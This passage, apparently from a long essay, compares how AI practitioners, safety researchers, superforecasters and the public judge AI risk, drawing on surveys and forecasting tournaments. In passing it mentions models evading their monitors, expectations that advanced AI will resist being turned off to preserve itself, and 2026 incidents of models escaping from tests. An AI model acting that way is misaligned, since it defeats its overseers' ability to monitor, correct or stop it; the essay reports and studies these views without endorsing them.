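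The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* treats Ballantyne's paper as an argument that people should stick to their own fields, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a good question about AI, because a lab that described all AI risk as technical would make its own staff the authorities on it. The post is less fair to Ballantyne, who doesn't object to people investigating other fields, only to confident answers from those who haven't mastered them.

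Levy and Varley are more sympathetic to trespassers in *Mind the guardrails*. They think people can have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but must also know how and to whom to defer. By this standard, a practitioner could reasonably write about AI and jobs after taking labour economists' work on automation very seriously.

### The parts of a risk judgement

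Breaking a risk into parts shows where practitioners' knowledge helps. Suppose we want to know how likely it is that an AI system running a regional power grid will cause a week-long blackout within ten years. This is a risk of an accident, far short of an existential one. AI must first become capable enough for the grid company to hand over control. The system must then make a serious error, and the safeguards, such as human operators and automatic cut-offs, must fail to contain it:

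P(blackout) = P(capability arrives) × P(system fails, if the capability arrives) × P(safeguards fail, if the system fails)

The ranges below are invented. They stand for what a careful person might consider plausible before consulting any specialists.

| Part | Who has relevant knowledge | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | Frontier lab researchers, people who track AI progress | 0.2–0.8 | 4 |
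| System fails | Practitioners who test and deploy such systems, grid engineers | 0.05–0.5 | 10 |
| Safeguards fail | Grid operators, security specialists, regulators | 0.1–0.8 | 8 |
| How much the harm matters | Hospital staff, economists, everyone who would lose power | not a probability | |

Multiplying the lowest values gives a probability of 0.001, and multiplying the highest gives 0.32, a 320-fold range. If a practitioner with early access to new models could narrow the first range to 0.4–0.6, the product would still span a 120-fold range, from 0.002 to 0.24. Even if the practitioner knew the first probability exactly, an 80-fold range would remain, because most of the uncertainty lies in the other two parts.

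These figures overstate our uncertainty, because the three parts are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If each value is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of products span a factor of about 26. The practitioner's knowledge reduces that to about 20, which is still only a modest difference.

Practitioners do better if they also know how such systems fail. If this practitioner can narrow the second range to 0.1–0.2, the full range shrinks from 120-fold to 24-fold. A grid operator who knows nothing about AI but can narrow the third range to 0.3–0.6 would reach only 80-fold alone. Together they can narrow it to 6-fold, with a probability between 0.012 and 0.072. Each therefore has a reason to consult the other, and no good reason to trust a confident estimate from someone who consulted nobody.

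Collins and Evans argue that combining expertise in this way requires only one side to understand the other's field well enough to talk about it, and that this side is then responsible for combining what both sides know. In Cumbria, that responsibility fell to the scientists. Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers might have done better with a go-between, such as a scientist from Greenpeace, who could put their case in terms the officials were used to.

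For existential risk, the argument depends heavily on the third part. Someone who believes that a superintelligent system would defeat any safeguard will set that probability close to 1 and treat only the first two parts as uncertain. In the example, fixing the third part at 1 would leave the practitioner with only a 3-fold range. Someone who expects laws, rival companies and ordinary human caution to stop most disasters will think that practitioners' experience leaves out much of what matters. So people who disagree about whether to trust practitioners may really disagree about whether safeguards would work. Training models gives some evidence about this, such as how easily a model evades its monitors, but very little about what governments would do.

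Specialists have no special authority over the last row of the table. Engineers, doctors and economists can describe what a week without power would do to a region, but whether cheaper electricity is worth a 2% chance of such a blackout is a matter of values. Collins and Evans distinguish the rights people have as specialists from those they have as citizens. Scientists have both, but as citizens they get no more say than anyone else.

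### Confidence at different distances

MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are often less certain of it than people one step removed, who rely on that knowledge without producing it. Uncertainty rises again among people who are hostile to the technology or have no connection with it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the people one step removed sit at the bottom of a trough. MacKenzie therefore calls the common assumption that those who know a technology best also trust it most an oversimplification.

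MacKenzie developed the idea in research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), summarises the case. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, favoured bombers and made the missiles' doubtful accuracy a campaign issue. People who worked closely on measuring accuracy had smaller doubts, and those who only relied on the figures were the most confident.

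Collins and Evans describe a similar pattern in science with the phrase "distance lends enchantment". Specialists in the middle of a dispute keep hearing counter-arguments, so they are slow to become certain. Other scientists learn about the dispute through condensed accounts from journals and colleagues. People who must act on the results usually face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to fund a project, and have little use for small uncertainties.

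If the trough applies to AI, executives, product managers and business customers will be the most confident that a model works as intended, and the researchers who trained it will have more doubts. A company's public assurances about safety usually come from its executives, so those assurances may sound more certain than its researchers are.

O'Donovan and colleagues made this prediction about AI and concluded that their survey supports it. Their evidence is mainly that AI researchers hold a wide range of views, but people can disagree with each other while each being certain. To test the trough, researchers would need to ask people at different distances from the same model how certain they are about it.

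The trough also describes people's confidence, not their accuracy. Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers and found that they were sometimes less able than users of their models to identify the models' shortcomings. Producers of knowledge were also hard to distinguish from users. The same is true in AI, where an engineer who builds a product on another company's model is both a user of the model and a producer of the product.

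*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* makes a related objection, that the graph's horizontal axis mixes distance with politics. Goldwater's doubts about missiles had more to do with what he wanted the country to buy than with his distance from the engineers. Distance from the technology doesn't neatly predict people's views on AI either. Coxon worked close to the centre of the technology and became one of its best-known opponents, while many enthusiasts on r/accelerate have probably never trained a model.

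### Pay, loyalty and the interests of critics

Employees of frontier labs often own shares in them, and it's uncomfortable to believe that the work that pays your mortgage might kill people. Loyalty can make this uncomfortable to believe even without a financial stake. Kahneman and Klein note that organisations typically suppress doubts and objections gradually as they commit to a major plan.

Even honest employees would give a skewed picture of the risk, because of who takes these jobs. People who think it's wrong to build frontier models mostly don't apply, and some employees who come to think so leave, as Coxon did. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. This could be due to pay, this kind of selection or better information.

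Critics and campaigners have interests too, as defenders of the labs point out. A campaign group needs donations, and an academic who has built a career on warning about AI would find it awkward to announce that the danger has passed. Drew Spartz's video reached millions only after he put "murder" in the title. Campaigners are also self-selected, since people who think AI is harmless don't volunteer for PauseAI. And someone who attacks an establishment may still depend on business. Pauling accused the medical profession of fraud while, as Ballantyne notes, makers of vitamin C tablets were paying for his campaign.

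Both sides have interests, so we can't dismiss one for having them and trust the other. But we should trust a statement less when it serves the speaker's interests. Suppose a lab employee would call a safe model safe 90% of the time, but would also call a dangerous one safe 60% of the time. Hearing "safe" should multiply our odds that the model is safe by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), while hearing "dangerous" should multiply our odds that it's dangerous by 4 (40 ÷ 10). For a campaigner with the opposite bias, the numbers are reversed, so a reassurance should count for more than a warning.

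To use this rule, we need to know what serves the speaker's interests, and people disagree about what serves the labs' interests. Those who took Hubinger's 10% for marketing believed alarm helps Anthropic. Someone who thinks alarm invites regulation will see the same number as an admission against interest.

People can judge some of this without technical knowledge. Collins and Evans say non-specialists can check, among other things, whether a claim is suspiciously self-serving and whether the person making it has been unreliable before. The Cumbrian farmers had dealt with the Sellafield authorities for years and trusted them less than a stranger would have. Someone who has kept track of a lab's past promises can likewise judge its new ones by that record.

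Labs' claims can also be harder to check than critics' claims. Anyone can look up a published paper and point out that a critic misread it, but outsiders usually have to take a lab's word for how an unreleased model behaved. The same amount of bias can therefore do more damage in the lab's claim, even though early access to models is one of the best reasons to listen to the lab's staff.

A lab that wanted to hear its employees' doubts could try a *premortem*, a method Klein devised. Before carrying out a plan, the team imagines that the plan has ended in disaster. Everyone spends two minutes writing down why, and the leader reads out a reason first, which makes it easier for the others to voice criticism. This could bring out worries that staff had kept to themselves, but it wouldn't reveal what a grid operator knows unless someone invited one.

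## How do practitioners' views of AI risk differ from other people's?

AI researchers and the public disagree more about how much good AI will do than about which harms to expect from it. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed researchers who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Only 9% of these researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. The gap was wider on whether AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Among the public, 36% didn't think it could, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

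The public and the researchers had the same top three when choosing harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was reduced social contact. The list came from the public survey, so this agreement covers only harms that the survey's writers had thought of. The public sample was British while the researchers worked in 92 countries, but the researchers based in Britain gave much the same answers as the rest.

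O'Donovan and colleagues report that Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found a similar pattern among 2,352 AI scientists. The scientists' most common view, held by 41% of them and 21% of the public, was that AI has both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts for a 2025 report and found them more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Many researchers also share the public's unease about the speed of AI development. In October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey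 in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That is a stronger position than thinking AI is developing too fast, since someone can dislike the pace without wanting anyone to enforce a slower one.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) were all more common answers.

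The 3.4% depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They did this by hand, using about fifty categories and putting each answer in up to three of them. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of this work and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. Several other categories are close to existential risk:

| Category | Share of answers |
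|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The five categories add up to 12% of answers, or a little less if some answers are in more than one category. That would put the combined group ahead of malicious use. But 12% is too high for existential risk alone, because someone who worries about alignment may be thinking of a system that makes bad medical decisions. If we also combine misuse, malicious use, overuse and uncritical use, they appear in nearly a quarter of answers. However we group the answers, most of these researchers worried more about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping human control.

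Karanam found that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in universities and in industry. Researchers in companies were somewhat more likely than others to name hype (7%, compared with 4%) or jobs (9%, compared with 7%). A researcher's expectations of AI made more difference than their employer. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Of those, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't inevitable. Hype was the top worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

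### How likely researchers think extinction is

The best-known survey of AI researchers seems to contradict this picture. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 researchers who got this version of the question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

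These are still the latest results in the series. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but was still promising the results in October 2025, when it published its *FAQ*, a defence of its methods. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and still used the 2023 answers for comparison. The models' 10% isn't independent evidence, since models learn about AI risk from what people have written.

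The share of people who name existential risk as their top worry (3%) and the median estimate of the chance of extinction (5%) measure different things, so the first doesn't refute the second, although some readers think it does. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worry most about misinformation because they can already see it happening, the median is 5% and nobody names extinction as their top worry. If three of them instead put the chance at 50% and worry about little else, while the other 97 put it at zero, the median is zero but 3% name extinction. We therefore can't work out either figure from the other, and a group of researchers could easily produce both.

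O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that the question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still worth having. Even rough guesses show that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, which people often used to deny. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes it down.

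Grace is right that the answers show widespread concern, but the 5% figure deserves little weight. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. When they then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X", their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question. Grace replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. That may be true, but if a few examples can change answers this much, the people answering probably had no definite number in mind.

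The wording also makes it hard to tell which outcomes respondents had in mind. "Disempowerment" could include a world in which everyone survives but people no longer control anything important. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and AI Impacts warns that summarising the result as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

Asking for a top worry has a different drawback, because a researcher who is terrified of extinction but slightly more afraid of war would not count as worried about extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, tried a third approach when it surveyed national security professionals between April and July 2026. It asked whether the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached the level at which they would stop pushing to keep America's lead in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61%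 of respondents put the probability at or above their own threshold. This question connects the risk to a decision, but the 61% may disagree about how dangerous AI is, since one person's threshold may be 0.1% and another's 20%.

### Who answers the surveys

Most researchers don't answer surveys, and those who do may hold different views from those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, but AI Impacts puts it at 4%, against 15% for its own, because the two groups count different things. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and 4,260 were in the final analysis (4.3%). AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, so the fairer comparison is with 7.6%. Counting only people who finished, the rates were 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for O'Donovan's survey.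 AI Impacts had the higher rate on both measures, probably in part because it paid people $50.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who respond are typical. AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' opinions from affecting whether they took part by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. But some people learn what the survey asks before deciding whether to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, read the questions and declined, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Of twelve people who told AI Impacts why they had declined in 2024, two said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

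The true median could be below 5% if the people who didn't respond were only slightly less worried than those who did. AI Impacts calculates that the 45th percentile of the answers was 5%, so at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more. If exactly 55% did, and fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have, then fewer than half of all the researchers would have given 5% or more, which puts the median below 5%. The concern would remain even then, because many researchers would still have given 5% or more.

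AI Impacts has a good answer to one version of this worry, that people obsessed with extinction filled in the survey and pushed the number up. Respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This doesn't rule out the opposite problem, that researchers who find the subject silly don't bother to reply. After the first survey, which had 355 respondents and nearly four times as many non-respondents, Grace (2017) acknowledged in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that "we don't know" the non-respondents' views.

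Differences in who answered are less likely to overturn the finding that few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry. If people with that worry had been only half as likely as everyone else to answer, the true share would be about 6.6% instead of 3.4%, still a small minority.

Selection has a much larger effect when people take part because they already care about the subject. In February 2026, attendees at an event for AI safety leaders estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly. The audience at a public Harvard University event answered a similar question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers from before the event with the AI Impacts results.

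| Group | Median probability |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | between 40% and 60% |

People who go out of their way to attend an event on existential risk are presumably more worried about it than most, and the Harvard organisers list this among the likely reasons for the difference. But it doesn't explain all of the difference. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to their question and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI advanced a lot in the two years or more between the surveys.

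The safety leaders' estimate is harder to interpret. They know the arguments for existential risk far better than the average machine learning researcher does, which is a reason to take their 25% seriously. But people who find those arguments weak seldom go on to lead a safety organisation. Similarly, a survey of priests would show that people who have studied theology for years mostly believe in God, but we wouldn't learn much from it about whether God exists.

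"Expert" can mean either someone who builds AI or someone who studies its dangers, and journalists don't always specify which. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, nearly all of whom had spent at least two years working on AI risk. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities.

### Tools or agents

Researchers also disagree with one another. To investigate why, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference. The 111 who responded (about 10%) rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

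Field found two clusters of answers. People in one cluster think of AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster expect advanced AI to be an agent that is hard to control and develops a drive to preserve itself. These beliefs support one another, since a system that resists being turned off is less like a controllable tool.

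Average ratings by occupation show how far safety researchers are from everyone else:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
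| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first four statements, academics and people in industry were much closer to each other than to the safety researchers. People in industry disagreed most strongly with the last statement, so their doubts about catastrophe didn't make them think safety work was pointless.

The averages in the safety column come from very few people. Field reports that safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten of the 111 respondents. But all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (11 ÷ 7 rounds to 1.57, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship programme that also funded the survey. The industry averages are consistent with a group of fourteen. With groups this small, one or two different respondents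 could change an average noticeably.

People can think catastrophic risks are overstated and still take them seriously. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the true risk is 1% but keeps hearing that it is 20% could hold both views.

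### Does learning about safety make people more worried?

The least worried people in Field's survey also knew the least about safety research. Field asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In the results, 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, but the abstract understates this as 21%.

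Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, not because they have read it and disagree. The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

The result looks stronger for *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of people who knew the term agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew the term, so the 15% is about four people. The safety researchers probably account for part of the gap, because their average of 1.29 is too low for any of the seven to have agreed. If all seven knew the term and we leave them out, the 15% rises to a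 little over 20%, which is still below 41%.

We can't tell from a correlation whether learning about safety makes people worried or whether worried people choose to read about safety. Joining a safety fellowship could also produce both the knowledge and the worry, by teaching people the vocabulary and surrounding them with colleagues who are afraid. In a small experiment by Field, participants read one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, but only 87 people reached this stage, or around 22 per text, and people can't learn much from a few minutes of reading.

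The larger AI Impacts survey also suggests that the link between familiarity with AI risk and concern about it is weak. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of catastrophe than those who had thought about them less. This is the same direction as in Field's survey, but the researchers who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. If ignorance explained most of the scepticism, we would expect their median to be much lower.

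### Why experts expect both more good and more harm

Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public but more likely to expect a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on any subject. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, so many of them aren't practitioners. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

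The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a major harm event by the end of 2050, meaning one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was an even chance of it by 2035. They mostly had in mind cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, which are far short of existential risk.

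These answers are consistent if experts expect AI to have a larger impact than the public expects. The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25. Someone who expects AI to change the world as much as electricity did will expect both more cures and more accidents than someone who expects it to change the world as much as credit cards did. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely than other researchers to name existential risk or alignment as their top worry, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

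Many of the public's worries about AI wouldn't count as a harm event, so the 35% figure doesn't capture them. Gradual job losses and loneliness, for example, have no date or death toll. Two-thirds of the public and about the same share of experts (68.4%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with only half of the superforecasters.

Expectations about AI's progress matter even more for the largest risks. The panel estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert put that probability at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains an assistant to human workers, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

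Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous each future would be and still give very different estimates of the overall risk. Suppose progress must be either rapid or slow, and both people put the risk at 10% if it is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). Someone who thinks it has an 80% chance should put it at 8.4%. If they argued only about whether AI is dangerous, they would miss that they disagree about how fast it will progress.

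Among experts on this panel who answered the impact question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose by only 0.2 points. The 2023 and 2024 surveys of researchers predate the summer 2026 incidents in which models escaped from tests, and they record what researchers thought before much of the evidence now in dispute existed.

### What people at frontier labs think

The evidence is least reliable for employees of frontier labs, the practitioners whose opinions attract the most attention. They are a small part of every survey of researchers described here, and they may be especially reluctant to answer questions about their employer's work.

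More than 1,100 practitioners signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 appeal for tools to pace AI development. It described "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories included senior staff, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. But the number of signatures doesn't show how common this view is, because we don't know how many employees read the statement and disagreed, or agreed but didn't sign for fear of losing their jobs. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could also have signed, since the statement asks for the option to slow down.

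## Whose forecasts about AI have proved more accurate?

AI experts have predicted the speed of AI progress better than superforecasters have, although both groups underestimated it. That doesn't necessarily make the experts better judges of existential risk. In the main study of this question, people who forecast short-term events accurately were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who forecast them badly.

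### The record before 2022

Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts forecast no better than newspaper readers, later looked for people who could do better. From 2011, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team of volunteers in a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The questions were about geopolitics and economics. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that the team won easily, beating even intelligence analysts. It won partly by finding the top 2% of its volunteers, the original superforecasters, and having them work together. Superforecasters stood out more for their willingness to change their minds than for their expertise in the subject.

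However, tournaments can only use questions with clear answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) lists this as a limit on what superforecasters have shown, because real problems are seldom so well defined.

Predictions about AI had a poor record. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often said that AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala could show only that some predictions had been too early, because nobody could yet tell which ones were right.

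### How to score a forecast

A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, in which the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Before the US elections of November 2026, superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa's Senate race, while prices on the betting market Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so neither forecast was impressive. One race can't show who forecasts better, so people average scores over many questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a better average for the superforecasters over 16 races, though the company sells their forecasts.

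### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their forecasts alone. They then debated online in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated again and revised their forecasts. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast accurately.

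The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT's release. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. On four questions about AI, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
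| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, and the other group's forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. Lower scores are better, and both are very poor, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

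The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to optimism about technology in their own fields.

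Across all subjects in the tournament, experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily be due to chance.

Educated members of the public, who answered similar questions for comparison, did much worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Superforecasters are mostly outsiders to AI, but very unusual ones. A typical newcomer to r/singularity is probably more like the public sample, so the superforecasters' success doesn't show that outsiders in general forecast as well as experts.

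But even the superforecasters and experts, taken individually, failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who predicts every year that no country will use a nuclear weapon will have an excellent score until a country uses one.

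### Combining many forecasts

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation, the equivalent of moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. The median forecasts may have been more accurate than assuming no change, though the evidence is weak, and they were not more accurate than extrapolating trends.

Combining forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose five people forecast that a model will score 20, 35, 45, 60 and 90 on a test, and it scores 50. Their errors average 20 points, but the median forecast, 45, is off by only 5. If all five had guessed too low, at 10, 20, 25, 30 and 45, their errors would average 24 points and the median would be off by 25. Taking the median doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone in the XPT expected AI to progress more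 slowly than it did.

Crowds of forecasters have a good record in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and betting contracts. The crowds' probabilities broadly matched how often events happened, but the analysis found systematic bias in some of the most consequential subjects.

### How much four AI questions can show

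On the four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If we treat the questions as independent, we can multiply these ratios to get about 65, so someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts' picture of AI progress by 65 to 1.

The four questions aren't independent, though. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised the scores on all of the tests. If we count the four questions as a single observation, the odds are closer to 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, and it applies only to forecasts about the speed of AI progress.

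Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. They included well-published researchers from industrial and academic labs, but the headline results don't separate people who train models from people who study them. The organisers also recruited through blogs and Twitter, and 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

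An earlier contest gives more direct evidence about practitioners. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities best matched what happened. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still expected too little progress. Practitioners therefore seem to have had an advantage on this kind of question, though Metaculus, which anyone could join, also did well.

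### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute started its regular panel, LEAP, in 2025. Most of its questions are about 2030 or later, but AI progress has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. One lucky answer would add nearly seven percentage points, but a score predicted for the end of 2030 still shouldn't have been reached within weeks.

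In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. Their median date for AI that could manage eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

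The biggest miss was in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of hard problems, by 2040. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve one until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date given by the researchers, who were forecasting their own field.

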